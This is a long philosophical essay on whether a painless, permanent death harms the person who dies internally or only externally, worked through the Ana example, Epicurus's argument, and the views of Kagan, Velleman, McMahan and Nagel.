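# Whether permanent death harms a person's own well-being or only their external well-being

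## The question and the terms it needs

The philosophy of death covers what death is, how it bears on the existence of persons, and whether it is bad for those who die. The Greek philosopher Epicurus famously answered no to the last question. In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, he urged his reader to get used to the belief that death is nothing to us. Most people instead regard death as one of the greatest losses a person can suffer, and they mean a loss to the person who dies, apart from the grief it causes others.

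The harm thesis is philosophers' name for the common belief that death is, at least sometimes, bad for the person who dies. It is hard to explain what this badness consists in. Someone who dies painlessly and permanently is never in a worse state than before, because afterwards they no longer exist to be in any state. If death still harms them, the harm seems to depend on what happens later, or fails to happen, and it is unclear why those facts should count towards how things go for *them*.

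Suppose Ana, a 40-year-old novelist with a half-written book, dies in her sleep one night. She has no warning and feels nothing. If she had not died then, she would have lived to 80, and those forty further years would have been good on the whole.

Ana's friends suffer, and readers who would have loved the book go without it. These harms are easy to understand, which is why Cyr, in *How Does Death Harm the Deceased?*, sets the suffering of loved ones aside. It is harder to say whether anything bad has happened to Ana and, if so, in what respect she is worse off. Cyr adds that the dispute is over whether death *can* harm the one who dies, which leaves open how often it does. The stipulation about good years therefore matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002, revised July 2026) has a parallel case in which Hilda dies painlessly at 25 with thirty years ahead of her. Her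 death looks bad for her if those years would mostly have gone well, but good for her if most of them would have been miserable.

### Well-being, internal and external

Well-being is how well things go for a person, for that person's own sake. The serenity of a Vermeer may be a good thing about the painting, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out, it is not good *for the painting*. *Faring Well and Getting What You Want* (Heathwood 2014) also distinguishes well-being from moral goodness, excellence and meaning. A bystander who drowns saving a child from a flood has done something splendid, but it did her no good. Similarly, Ana's manuscript might have become a masterpiece, and its loss might be a real loss to literature, but that leaves open whether finishing it would have been good for Ana.

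Philosophers disagree about what is intrinsically good for people, meaning good for them in itself and not merely because of what it leads to. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted the answers into three kinds, and this classification has become standard. Hedonists hold that a person's life goes better the more pleasure and the less pain it contains. Desire-fulfilment theorists hold that it goes better the more the person's desires are fulfilled. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or developing one's abilities, are good for people, and others, such as betrayal, are bad for them, regardless of what they want.

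These theories differ in which facts they think can affect a person's well-being. Here, internal well-being means the part that depends on the state of the person's body and mind while they exist. External well-being means any part that depends on facts outside their body and mind, such as whether a project succeeds after their death. Hedonists think well-being has no external part, since pleasure and pain are states of mind. Desire theorists can hardly avoid accepting one. If Ana wants her friends to be honest with her and they lie to her undetected, her desire is unfulfilled whatever she believes.

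The best-known argument for the external part is Robert Nozick's experience machine. Suppose Ana could plug herself in for life and have every experience of writing a great novel while writing nothing. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a big mistake. If he was right, something beyond Ana's states of mind matters to how well she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being warns against rejecting hedonism because of this one case, and there is some contrary evidence about ordinary judgement. In a series of studies, Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, found that lay people's use of terms such as "happy", "doing well" and "good life" is far more sensitive to a person's psychological condition than to external conditions. These findings cannot settle what well-being is, but they make the common view of death harder to explain, because people who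 judge lives mainly by psychological condition would not be expected to see a grave loss in a death that nobody felt.

### Three meanings of "external"

The word "external" covers at least three different things, and arguments about death go wrong when they slide from one to another.

A fact lies *outside the moment* if it is no part of how the person is at the time in question. When Ana is 40, for example, her happiness at 20 lies outside the moment. The nearest established term is Raibley's "momentary well-being internalism", from *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being*, which is the thesis that how well off someone is at a time does not depend on anything that happens at any other time. Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, accepts a thesis of this kind about momentary well-being, but he treats the value of a whole life differently. He excludes events at other times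 but not present events outside the person, so on his view a lie that someone tells behind Ana's back this afternoon can count towards how she is faring this afternoon.

That same lie is *outside the person*. It is not part of Ana's body or mind now, and it never will be if she never finds out and nobody treats her differently. The definition of external well-being uses this meaning.

A fact may also lie *outside the life*, because it concerns the world after the person has died or before they existed. Parfit describes an exiled parent who can never learn what becomes of his children. Their lives go badly while he is alive, partly because of mistakes he made in raising them. Parfit argues that this is bad for him on the version of the desire theory that counts only desires about one's own life, because he strongly wanted to be a successful parent. In a second case, the children's troubles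 begin only after he dies. Parfit sees no reason to count the failure in the first case but not the second, since the parent would not have known about it in either. A hedonist would not count it in either case.

Parfit also notes that when a man cuts his cheek while shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he once lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut. Nobody thinks this affects Confucius's interests. The fate of Ana's book can matter to Ana only if it has a stronger connection to her life than that.

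Four facts about Ana show how the meanings come apart.

| Fact | Outside her state at 40? | Outside her body and mind at every moment? | Outside her whole life? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was happy at 20 | Yes | No | No |
| A friend lied about her when she was 35, and she never knew | Yes | Yes | No |
| Her life stops at 40 and does not run on to 80 | Yes | Yes | No |
| After her death a stranger finishes her book badly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

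The missing years are hard to classify. The stopping of Ana's heart is an event in her body, but the absence of the next forty years is not a state of her body or mind at any time. In that respect it resembles the friend's lie. Yet it concerns how long her own life lasts, and what is absent is forty years of the things that make up internal well-being, such as pleasures, thoughts and mornings at the desk. The fate of the book concerns paper and readers. Someone could think that nothing done to the manuscript makes any difference to Ana and still think that the missing years are a terrible loss to her. Calling both "external" without distinguishing them further overlooks that position.

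### Dying, death and being dead

"Death" is ambiguous too. Rosenbaum (1986), in *How to Be Dead and Not Care*, separates three things the word can mean. Dying is the process that leads to being dead. It happens while the person is alive, and it can hurt. Death, in his strict use, is the point at which the person becomes dead, and it may take no time. Being dead is what follows. Ana's dying takes a few minutes while she sleeps, her death comes at some instant before dawn, and she is dead from then on.

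The phrase "being dead" suggests a condition that somebody is in, which is odd if the dead person no longer exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on death addresses this with an idea from the philosopher Jay Rosenberg. To say that Socrates is dead today is, roughly, to say that he died before today, which can be true even if he no longer exists.

The dispute rests on the assumption that the dead do not exist. Rosenbaum accepts it on Epicurus's behalf, and Cyr takes it from Thomas Nagel, whose 1970 essay "Death" opened the modern debate. Cyr invites readers who believe in an afterlife to treat the problem as hypothetical. Fred Feldman, who named the assumption the "termination thesis", rejects it because he thinks a person can go on existing for a while as a corpse. This makes little difference, since a corpse feels nothing and cremation would soon end Ana's existence even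 on Feldman's account.

Permanent death means ceasing to exist and never existing again, and the second condition matters. Suppose a machine could take Ana apart, store the pieces and rebuild her a year later, and the rebuilt woman really would be Ana. The encyclopedia's author thinks such gaps would not greatly upset people. If so, what they mind about death can hardly be nonexistence itself, since Ana would not exist during that year.

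### Epicurus's argument

In the letter, Epicurus argues that "good and evil imply awareness, and death is the privation of all awareness", and that "when death is come, we are not" (Robert Drew Hicks's translation). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on death fills in the steps he left out. It uses "extrinsically" to describe how something is good or bad for someone because of something other than itself.

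1. Pleasant experiences are the only things intrinsically good for a person, and painful ones the only things intrinsically bad.
2. So nothing is intrinsically good or bad for a person unless it is an experience.
3. A person's death is not an experience.
4. So a person's death is neither intrinsically good nor intrinsically bad for them.
5. Something is extrinsically good or bad for a person only if it brings them things that are intrinsically good or bad for them.
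6. A person's death brings them no experiences.
7. So, by steps 2, 5 and 6, a person's death is neither extrinsically good nor extrinsically bad for them.
8. Whatever is good or bad for a person is so either intrinsically or extrinsically.
9. So a person's death is neither good nor bad for them.

Step 3 would hold even if Ana had been awake, since a person can experience a jog down the street without the jog itself being an experience. Step 6 relies on the assumption about existence. Once Ana is dead, she no longer exists, so her death cannot cause her to have any experiences.

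The argument works best if "death" means being dead. Dying can be painful, and Epicurus has no reason to deny that dying painfully is bad for a person. Ana slept through the process, so if the argument is sound, nothing bad happened to her that night.

Most objections are to steps 1 and 5. Desire theorists and objective list theorists reject the hedonism in step 1, so they can hold that an unfinished book is bad for Ana even if she feels nothing. Even a hedonist can object to step 5, because it counts what an event brings a person but ignores what it deprives them of. The deprivation account starts from that omission and holds that death is bad for Ana because it deprives her of good years. Epicurus makes a remark relevant to lost years in the letter, where he says that the wise seek the most pleasant time and not merely the longest, just as people choose the more pleasant food over the larger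 portion. But Ana's further years would have been pleasant, and most people would accept more of the food they prefer.

Cyr finds two further arguments in the line about death having come. One is that a harm requires someone who exists to suffer it. The other is that a harm must occur at some time, which raises the timing question: when, if ever, is Ana worse off than she would have been?

Rosenbaum reconstructs the argument without assuming hedonism. He holds that a state of affairs is bad for a person only if they can experience it at some time. They can experience only what begins before their death, and their being dead does not begin before their death, so it is not bad for them. He supports the first premise with cases like that of a deaf man and an atrocious performance of a Mozart symphony, which cannot be bad for the man because he cannot hear it. That seems right, but Rosenbaum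 has stipulated that the awful sound is the only thing wrong with the performance. The case therefore does little to show that a person must be able to experience whatever is bad for them.

He also uses "experience" more broadly than it first appears. In his sense, someone exposed to low-level radiation has an experience even if they notice nothing, because he requires only that the thing can have some effect on the person. His premise is therefore close to the intrinsic-change requirement, the claim that something benefits or harms a person only if it makes a difference to their intrinsic properties, meaning the properties they have because of how they are in themselves. Ana's being dead makes no such difference to her, so whether it can harm her depends on whether something must change a person in order to harm them.

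## Must a harm change the person harmed?

Rosenbaum's symphony case gives the intrinsic-change requirement little support. Shelly Kagan argued for the requirement more directly, and Christopher Belshaw later based an account of harm on a similar idea. *The Limits of Well-Being* (Kagan 1992) traces how philosophers widened their accounts of well-being from pleasure to include other states of mind, and then facts outside the mind. Kagan thinks the last step went too far.

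His argument is about benefits, but Hawkins (2015), in *Well-Being: What Matters Beyond the Mental?*, notes that he could make the same argument about harms. Adapted from her reconstruction, the version for harms goes like this:

1. Any fall in a person's well-being is a harm to that person.
2. Whatever harms a person makes a difference to that person's intrinsic properties.
3. A person is nothing more than a body and a mind.
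4. So a person's well-being falls only if there is some difference in the intrinsic properties of their body or mind.

If this is right, merely relational changes cannot harm or benefit anyone. These are changes only in a person's relational properties, which she has because of how she is related to other people or things. If Ana's sister gives birth on the other side of the world, Ana becomes an aunt, even if she is asleep and nothing in her body or mind changes. On Kagan's view, becoming an aunt is not in itself good for Ana, though hearing the news by phone the next morning can benefit her by making her happy.

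Kagan is sympathetic to counting the body as part of the person, so he can allow harms that nobody feels. A tumour that Ana never notices still changes her body. Someone who thought a person was only a mind could use the same argument to conclude that only mental states matter. Hawkins points out that including the body makes little difference to Kagan's disagreement with desire theorists, because most of the outside facts they count toward well-being are neither mental nor bodily.

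Whether something makes a "difference" to a person also depends on what their state is compared with. King (2018), in *Pulling Apart Well-Being at a Time and the Goodness of a Life*, distinguishes temporal comparisons, with the person's earlier state, from counterfactual ones, with the state they would otherwise have been in. If a passer-by pulls Ana out of the path of a bus, she is no better off than she was a minute earlier, but much better off than she would have been. The rescue plainly benefits her, so the intrinsic-change requirement is plausible only if it uses the counterfactual comparison.

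### Whether there is anything in it for the person

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Kagan finds the underlying idea overwhelmingly plausible but admits that he has no argument for it. He offers something closer to an explanation of its appeal. A blog post, *Welfare and the Good Life* (2005), quotes him as saying that unless a benefit made some intrinsic difference in the person, there would be "nothing in it for him".

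Hawkins describes a case that shows the appeal of requiring a harm or benefit to change the person. A woman very much wants a certain event to happen, and somebody makes it happen, knowing that she will never find out. Desire theorists have to say that she is now better off, and Hawkins grants that it can seem very odd to call this a benefit to her.

*Welfare and the Good Life* later concludes that Kagan's argument slides between different senses of "affecting" someone. One way to develop the charge is to distinguish a change *in* a person, such as a burn, from a change in how things stand *with* a person, such as the birth of a niece. It is close to a truism that a benefit must affect the person in one of these senses, but this does not establish Step 2, which requires a change in the person.

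Hawkins also objects that step 2 looks convincing only when people think about a particular kind of case. She separates two ideas that philosophers often treat as one when they say that more matters than states of mind. The first is that certain events matter to a person's well-being whether or not the person knows about them, and the second is that it is good for a person to know the important facts about their own life.

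These ideas can conflict. Suppose Ana wants her husband to be faithful. He may be faithful or unfaithful, and in either case she may or may not know the truth. If she has no separate desire for knowledge, a desire theorist will say that she does equally well in the two cases where he is faithful. Someone who valued only knowledge would say that she does equally well in the two cases where she knows the truth, even though he is unfaithful in one of them.

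Knowledge is a relational good, because whether Ana *knows* that her husband is faithful depends partly on him, so Step 2 excludes it as a benefit. But Hawkins thinks it is much more plausible that a stranger's secret favour does a person no good than that knowledge of their own life does them no good. She concludes that Kagan's argument is not decisive. This seems right, because Step 2 is a claim about every possible benefit and must hold for the most attractive relational goods as well as the least attractive.

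### A person and a person's life

Even if a person is only a body and a mind, a person's *life* seems to include more. Ana's life includes her friendships, her marriage and the lie that a friend told about her when she was 35. Kagan observes in a footnote to the 1992 paper that being well off might therefore differ from having one's life go well.

Kagan (1994), in *Me and My Life*, argues that philosophers have confused a person's well-being with the quality of that person's life, and suggests that different standards may apply to them. King quotes his claim that some changes "might constitute changes in the quality of a person's life" without changing the person's level of well-being. The friend's lie could be such a change, making Ana's life worse while leaving Ana exactly as well off as before. The same distinction allows the view that death is bad for a person's life but not for the person.

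This dispute can persist even if both sides mean the same thing by "life". Campbell (2006) illustrates this with an analogy in *Phenomenal Well-Being*. Frank thinks that good sleep includes not having insects crawl over him, while Beth thinks that insects he never feels are irrelevant. They may mean different things by "sleep", or have different views about what Frank is. But they may agree about both and still disagree about what can make his sleep worse. Campbell thinks that most hedonists are like Beth in this last case. They accept that a husband's secret affair is part of his wife's life, but deny that it makes her life any worse unless it affects her experience. Kagan can disagree with them about her life while agreeing that she herself is no worse off.

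He acknowledges that if well-being covers so little, it may also matter less than people usually suppose. In many cases, pursuing what he calls external personal goods will be more important than pursuing well-being, and a life that goes well may be one of those goods.

*Welfare and the Good Life* asks what the point of such a revision would be, since someone who used to promote well-being, broadly understood, could go on promoting the same things under two names. That is a fair objection if the question is what to promote. But the harm thesis says that death is bad *for the one who dies*, so it matters a good deal whether a bad thing belongs to the person or only to the life.

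### Well-being at a moment

David Velleman also separates how a person is doing at a given moment from how the person's life goes, but he excludes events at other times from momentary well-being, not events outside the person. In *Well-Being and Time*, he appeals to ordinary judgements. When a man dies in the middle of his work, nobody says that he had been faring worse and worse towards the end because he kept forming ambitions that death would leave unfulfilled. Similarly, an adult's success may make up for a deprived childhood, but nobody thinks the childhood was less bad because the child's hopes came true thirty years later.

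Velleman concedes that later events could affect a person's earlier well-being without backward causation. If well-being consisted in a relation between present desires and later events, a later event could determine how well off someone had been, much as it can make a liar of someone who made a promise. He rejects the idea because of the judgements it would commit people to.

Velleman asks the reader to imagine two lives with equal sums of momentary well-being. One begins in deprivation and rises, through struggle, to success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins in bliss and declines into a miserable old age. He thinks most people would judge the rising life to be better. If they are right, the value of a whole life is not the sum of how well off the person is at each moment.

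On Velleman's account, what matters is how events are related as parts of a story. He doubts the simpler explanation that good things count for more when they come late. Suppose a politician, knowing nothing else about his life, could choose whether to have ten successful years in his thirties or in his fifties. Velleman suspects that the politician would be indifferent. He would start to care if he learned that the later decade would complete a long climb and that the earlier one would come just before a collapse.

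He makes the same point by comparing two lives that each include ten years of a troubled marriage. In the first, the couple divorce and the person goes on to a happy second marriage. In the second, the couple work through their problems and are happy together afterwards. The person may be equally well off day by day in both lives, but the bad years are wasted in the first life, whereas in the second they become the foundation of something good.

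Readers may not really hold the sums equal when they consider these cases. A couple who have saved their marriage would probably take pleasure in having done so, which would add to their momentary well-being. Velleman considers a similar suspicion about the rising and falling lives, and replies that people would explain their preference by the trend, not by hidden differences in the amounts. He also doesn't need readers to agree with his verdicts. If the value of a life were simply a sum, it would make no sense even to consider whether two lives with equal sums differ in value, and it plainly does.

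Velleman explains the gap by saying people have two points of view. A person lives through one moment after another, and can also care about their life as a whole. He thinks each point of view gives the person real interests, and that neither set reduces to the other. He assumes a cow cannot think of itself as lasting through time, so it cannot care about any sequence of good moments. He infers that the cow's good moments do not add up to anything for the cow, and that an early death does not harm it. An early death can harm a person because it can spoil a life story the person can care about.

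This resembles Kagan's distinction between a person and a life, except that Kagan thinks the value of a life can vary while the person's well-being stays the same. Velleman takes the value of a life to be how well it goes for the person living it, which makes it part of that person's well-being. Saying that something is bad for a life therefore leaves open whether it is bad for the person.

King distinguishes well-being from the value of a life more sharply, arguing that more well-being during some period can make a life *worse*, even when everything else is equal. Frances, a painter whose theme is poverty, could spend the year before her first success comfortably at her parents' house or miserably in two badly paid jobs. Her paintings and later career would be the same either way. King thinks the life with the miserable year suits her better and is the better life for her. One might object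 that other things are not equal, since the harder life has a more fitting shape. King replies that this difference in shape consists only in the difference in well-being, set against the same background. That answers the objection, but the case still depends on the judgement that the misery suits her, which King admits is contentious.

### Two experience requirements

Many people are inclined to think that nothing can harm a person unless it affects their experience. McMahan (1988) shows in *Death and the Value of Life* that this view has two versions, with different implications for death.

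His *narrow experience requirement* is the principle that an event can be bad for a person only if the person experiences it as bad. If this is true, death cannot be bad for Ana. The prospect of dying might have frightened her, but she does not experience her death, so she does not experience it as bad.

His *wide experience requirement* is the principle that an event can be bad for a person only if it makes some difference to their conscious experience. Death meets this requirement. Ana never experiences her death, but it ends her experience, and without it she would have had forty more years of thoughts and pleasures. Someone who accepts the wide requirement therefore need not agree with Epicurus. However, the requirement is only a necessary condition, so meeting it does not show that her death is bad for her.

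The table compares these principles with the intrinsic-change requirement.

| Event | Can it be bad for Ana on the narrow requirement? | On the wide requirement? | On the intrinsic-change requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A painful burn | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A tumour that disappears before it has any effect on her experience | No | No | Yes |
| A lie that never has any effect on her | No | No | No |
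| A painless death in her sleep | No | Yes | Disputed |

The last entry depends on whether having no states at all counts as a difference in Ana, or whether she must differ at a time when she exists.

According to McMahan, people often confuse the narrow and wide requirements. The confusion is understandable, because anything a person experiences as bad makes a difference to their experience, so whatever meets the narrow requirement also meets the wide one. A counterexample to the wide requirement is therefore also a counterexample to the narrow one. Philosophers usually attack both with the same example, a person whose supposed admirers secretly despise them.

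Given McMahan's distinction, someone can think that death is a catastrophe for the person who dies without first showing that unfelt contempt is bad for its target. They could even think that secret contempt is harmless as long as it never affects the target's experience. People who confuse the two requirements may miss this, and may also think Epicurus's case is stronger than it is. A reader may accept that nothing can harm them without affecting their experience, and then conclude that death cannot harm them because they will not feel it. That conclusion needs the narrow requirement, which is much harder to accept.

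### The man whose friends betray him

Nagel describes a man whose friends betray him, whose acquaintances ridicule him behind his back, and who is despised by people who treat him politely. If none of this ever affects his body or mind, each of the three requirements implies that it does not harm him.

Most desire theorists will disagree, as they do about the undetected lie to Ana. Parfit describes an exception, a theory that counts only preferences about what people can detect in their own minds. On that theory, a deception that the victim never discovers does not affect the victim's well-being.

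Nagel thinks the betrayed man suffers a misfortune. Someone who accepts one of the three requirements can say that betrayal is bad because people suffer when they learn of it. But then it is unclear why learning of it should make them suffer. If betrayal is bad for people even before they learn of it, as Nagel suggests, their distress makes sense, because they have discovered that something bad was already happening to them.

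This reply is strong against anyone who says that nothing was wrong before the discovery, but it is weaker as an argument about well-being. People can be distressed to learn that a stranger was betrayed, or that a fire destroyed a painting they had never seen. In each case something bad had already happened, but it need not have made *them* worse off. The man's distress shows that he thinks betrayal is bad, but it doesn't settle whether the betrayal made him worse off or was bad in some other way.

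Kagan's distinction provides an alternative. Campbell quotes Kagan's version of the case, which Kagan credits to Nagel. A businessman dies contented, believing that his family loves him, his community respects him and his company is thriving. In fact his wife cheated on him, his children were nice to him so that they could borrow the car, his neighbours wanted his donations, and his partner was embezzling from the company. Someone who accepts Kagan's distinction can say that the businessman had a bad life but was well off. If he had found out, he would have been upset about what his life was really like. They can therefore accept Nagel's point that the badness came before any discovery, but deny that the man was worse off.

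Ordinary reactions do not clearly support either description. Many people would feel sorry for the businessman himself, which suggests they think something bad happened to him. But the case is hard to judge as stipulated, because real contempt usually leads to small slights and withheld invitations, and people may be reacting to these harms even though the example excludes them.

The person's own judgement is not much more help. Campbell imagines Jackie, who is happily married and does not know that her husband is having an affair with her sister. She sees a film about a woman in the same situation and judges that woman's life very pitiable. When she later learns the truth, she may decide that her own life is not pitiable, because it also contains friendships and projects that she had undervalued. Campbell thinks it is hard to say which judgement better reflects how her life is going for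 her.

The case shows what accepting the intrinsic-change requirement involves, though it does not refute it. Two people whose bodies and minds are alike throughout their lives must be equally well off, even if one has loyal friends and the other has none. A friend who spends thirty years quietly defending the man's reputation does him no good unless it affects his body or mind. The requirement is hardest to accept when applied to what people want for those they love. A parent who hopes that a child's friends are genuine seems to want this for the child's own sake, and well-being was supposed to be what is good for a person for that person's own sake. Kagan's defender has to say that the parent wants the child's life to go well, which is different from wanting the child to be well off.

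Anyone who rejects the requirement must accept that something can harm a person without making any difference in them. They also have to say which relations affect well-being, since nobody thinks that the cut cheek harmed Confucius. Desire theorists can answer that it is the relations the person cares about, but then they have to accept that a stranger's secret favour makes its recipient better off.

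Rejecting the requirement would also not be enough to show that death is a harm, because Epicurus demands that the victim exist when the misfortune occurs. McMahan calls this the *existence requirement*. He imagines a man on holiday on a remote island whose life's work collapses back home on Friday. The news would reach him on Monday, but a shark kills him on Sunday. Someone who accepts the existence requirement can agree that the collapse was a terrible misfortune for him, even though he never learned of it, because he was alive on Friday. The same reasoning does not apply to the forty years that Ana misses, because she does not exist during any of them.

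## Why permanent death looks like an external harm

Two arguments suggest that if Ana's death harms her, it can do so only through facts outside her. The first compares her with a woman who lives on, and the second compares death with a very long pause. Both arguments are reconstructions, though they draw on published cases.

### Two women alike until one of them dies

Imagine a distant planet that matches Earth in every detail until the night Ana dies. A woman there called Bea has had exactly the same bodily and mental states as Ana since birth, down to the dream she is having as she sleeps. Ana dies. Bea wakes up the next morning and lives to 80, just as Ana would have done if she had not died. The matching-lives argument goes like this:

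1. Until Ana dies, she and Bea are exactly alike in body and mind.
2. A person's internal well-being at a time depends only on their body and mind at that time.
3. So, while both women exist, Ana's internal well-being is never lower than Bea's.
4. Once Ana is dead, she has no state of body or mind, so she has no level of internal well-being.
5. So there is no time at which Ana's internal well-being is lower than Bea's.
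6. Ana's death reduces her internal well-being only if there is some time at which that well-being is lower than it would have been, and Bea's shows what it would have been.
7. So Ana's death does not reduce her internal well-being.
8. Whatever harms a person reduces either their internal or their external well-being.
9. So if Ana's death harms her, it reduces her external well-being.

The conclusion is conditional. Epicurus could accept all nine steps and add that Ana's death does not harm her.

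Step 1 leaves out the few minutes that Ana spends dying, when her failing heart makes her body differ from Bea's. If bodily damage counts towards internal well-being, Ana may be slightly worse off than Bea for those minutes. But that cannot be the loss people have in mind, because if Bea's heart had failed in the same way and then recovered, nobody would think she had suffered anything comparable to Ana's death.

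In *Death as a fact of life*, Sušnik (2020) gives a similar argument without the double. He assumes that hedonism is true and that there is a limit to how much pleasure a person can feel at once. He imagines someone who lives at that limit for thirty years and dies painlessly in her sleep, when she would otherwise have had more years at the limit. If living longer would have made her better off, he reasons, she must have been worse off while living the shorter life, yet she was as well off as anyone could be at every moment of it.

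Both arguments assume that being worse off means being worse off at some time. This assumption is step 6 of the matching-lives argument, and it is the easiest step to doubt. Two novels could match word for word for 200 pages, after which one ends and the other continues for another 200 good pages. The shorter novel is not worse on any page, but there is less of it. Similarly, Bea's life contains eighty years of internal well-being and Ana's contains forty, even though Ana's level is never lower than Bea's. Someone who thinks the total matters can reject step 6.

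This reply needs a further argument to show that having less life is bad *for Ana*, since a short novel is not harmed by being short.

### A pause of three hundred years

Nagel thinks that people would not mind a long interruption of their lives if it did not shorten their conscious lives. He imagines suspended animation, in which a person is frozen for 300 years and then resumes conscious life. To that person, the interval might seem like just an abrupt change of scene. If this ever becomes possible, Nagel says, it will be inappropriate to pity those who are "temporarily out of circulation".

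Nagel's judgement about the pause supports an argument about where the harm of death lies. Suppose a clinic freezes two healthy 40-year-olds, Carl and Dev, in exactly the same way. After 300 years it thaws Carl, who goes on to live forty more good years. Nobody ever thaws Dev. The pause argument goes like this:

1. Carl and Dev go through the same freezing, and no earlier difference between them matters here.
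2. The freezing is not a grave harm to Carl.
3. The freezing is a grave harm to Dev.
4. If the freezing is a grave harm to only one of them, some relevant difference between them explains why.
5. The only relevant difference is that Carl later wakes up and Dev does not.
6. So the freezing is a grave harm to Dev because of a later fact.

Nagel claims that a pause is not a misfortune *in itself*. Carl might still wake to find that everyone he loved died centuries ago, which would be terrible for him. To set that grief aside, suppose that the clinic freezes and thaws his family and friends along with him.

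Step 3 might also seem wrong, because perhaps the freezing harmed neither man and Dev's misfortune was that the clinic later failed to thaw him. Even then, the harm to Dev would still depend on what happened after the freezing. In any case, if nobody does anything further to Dev, the freezing is the last thing that ever happens to him, and it is natural to say that it deprived him of the rest of his life.

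### Later, but still part of the life

The pause argument shows, at most, that the harm lies outside the moment of stopping. A fact can come after that moment and still concern the person's own life, so the harm need not be like posthumous disgrace, which depends on what other people do after the person is gone.

Suppose rain interrupts a football match at half-time. The players walk off in the same way whether or not they will come back, so nothing about that moment settles whether the rain has deprived anyone of the second half. But whether there is a second half is still a fact about the match, unlike the fact that a newspaper later prints the wrong score.

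In Carl's case, the later fact that matters is that he has forty more years of thoughts, friendships and pleasures. The clinic's actions matter to him because they lead to those years. Thawing his body would do him no good if he never regained consciousness, and he would lose nothing if he somehow woke up without the clinic's help. A rumour about Dev, by contrast, concerns other people's beliefs and can spread without affecting how much life he has.

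Dev's missing years, like Ana's, concern how long his own life lasts, but their absence is not a state of his body or mind. The pause argument leaves open how such an absence could harm him.

### Frozen people and people in pieces

One might object that the pause argument is not about death, since a frozen person has not ceased to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on death supports this objection. It defines dying as losing the capacity for the activities by which an organism sustains itself. A frozen embryo is not using this capacity but still has it, because warming the embryo would restart those activities. On this account the embryo is alive, and warming it *revives* it rather than *restoring* its life, which would mean giving back a capacity it had lost. If Carl and Dev are like the embryo, neither of them dies when the clinic freezes them.

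This may matter less than it seems. If Dev stays frozen for ever in perfect condition, he never dies and never ceases to exist, yet his loss looks as great as Ana's. Nagel similarly thinks almost everyone would be indifferent between dying immediately and falling into a coma, then dying twenty years later without waking up. People seem to care about the conscious life they would get, and very little about whether their body survives in the meantime.

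Still, the objection is right that Dev's case differs from death. Dev exists in year 310, and his body is then in a different state than if the clinic had thawed him. So someone could say that he is worse off *at that time* and the harm is internal. This is much harder to say about Ana, who no longer exists. A closer parallel would need a pause during which the person does not exist.

The encyclopedia describes a machine, the Disassembler-Reassembler, that takes a person apart and rebuilds them. According to the encyclopedia, a person whose atoms were in storage would be neither alive nor in existence. Suppose the machine takes Carl and Dev apart in the same way and reassembles only Carl 300 years later. Both men seem to have died and ceased to exist, but only Dev's death is permanent. If the reassembled man is Carl, the pause argument applies as before.

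It is controversial whether the man who steps out is Carl. The encyclopedia entry suggests an account of material objects on which chopping someone into bits ends their existence for good, so the man would be a mere copy. Merricks (2001) raises another problem for reassembly in *How to Live Forever without Saving your Soul*. If someone gathered the atoms that made up Merricks's body when he was five and arranged them as they were then, the result might be a body, but not his. So having the same atoms in the same arrangement is not enough, and it seems arbitrary to suppose that the atoms present at death are special.

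The opposite worry is that disassembly does not end anything's existence. Merricks considers a watch taken apart for cleaning. He notes that some people will say it still exists as a scattered object, because all its parts are still there. If the same is true of people, Carl and Dev still exist while in storage.

Merricks's example of a time machine avoids this worry. The traveller disappears, leaving no parts behind, and reappears later, having skipped the time in between. Suppose that Carl and Dev both disappear, and that Carl reappears 300 years later but Dev never does. Merricks thinks that gaps like Carl's seem possible. People might rule them out because they think that the same person can exist at two times only if some condition, such as following a continuous path through space and time, is met. Merricks replies that there is no good reason to believe that any informative condition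 is both necessary and sufficient for being the same person.

He concedes that human intuitions about what is possible may be too weak to settle the question. *The Metaphysical Problem of Intermittent Existence and the Possibility of Resurrection* (2003) makes the stronger claim that a human organism can cease to exist through cremation or decay and later live again.

If such gaps are impossible, these versions of the argument fail at step 2, because Carl never returns and loses as much as Dev does. The frozen version would remain, but it is less like death.

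### Why the conclusion is hard to accept

If the harm of Ana's death is external, it is the same broad kind of harm as that of an undetected lie or a scandal after her funeral. That classification conflicts with three common intuitions about death.

People tend to think that the person who dies is the one who loses. When Ana dies, her friends lose her company, but she seems to lose everything she had. People think the same way when a death seems to be a blessing. A family that agrees to end treatment for a woman in incurable pain usually believes that her death spares *her* further suffering. *Epicureanism and euthanasia* argues that Epicurean arguments undermine this belief too, because a death that cannot harm the person who dies cannot benefit that person either.

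The matching-lives argument also implies that escaping agony by dying could benefit a person only externally. Suppose Bea wakes up to a year of agony that Ana has escaped by dying. Ana has no level of internal well-being during that year, so her internal well-being is never higher than Bea's. The implication is hard to believe, because pain is the clearest example of something that is bad for a person internally. People who are not already Epicureans therefore have a good reason to doubt step 6.

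The loss also seems to be among the gravest. Rubio (2021), in *Death's Shadow Lightened*, points out that people let surgeons cut into them and remove organs to postpone death, even if only for a few years. It is also hard to pay someone to die unless the money goes to somebody else. He infers that an account of death's badness must do more than find *something* bad associated with dying. "Harm" depends on context, just as "tall" can apply to a six-foot player in a children's basketball league but not among professionals. A trivial setback can count as a harm in some contexts, but the harm of death has to be very great.

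This is a fair test, although Rubio concludes that no account passes it and that death is therefore less bad than people think. He also acknowledges that some of death's special role in moral thinking may have another source, since killing might be wrong partly because it is disrespectful. But disrespect would not explain why people accept painful surgery to avoid dying of natural causes.

Finally, death seems to be a different kind of harm from slander after death. Nagel imagines that, after a writer dies, people come to believe that his brother wrote all the works that made him famous. Nagel counts this as an injury to the writer. Even if he is right, the false belief takes away credit for things the writer did, whereas an early death prevents him from doing or feeling anything more.

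Hedonists can treat death differently from events after it if they judge an event by its effect on the balance of pleasure and pain in a person's whole life. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, death can change that balance, but nothing that happens after a person has ceased to exist can.

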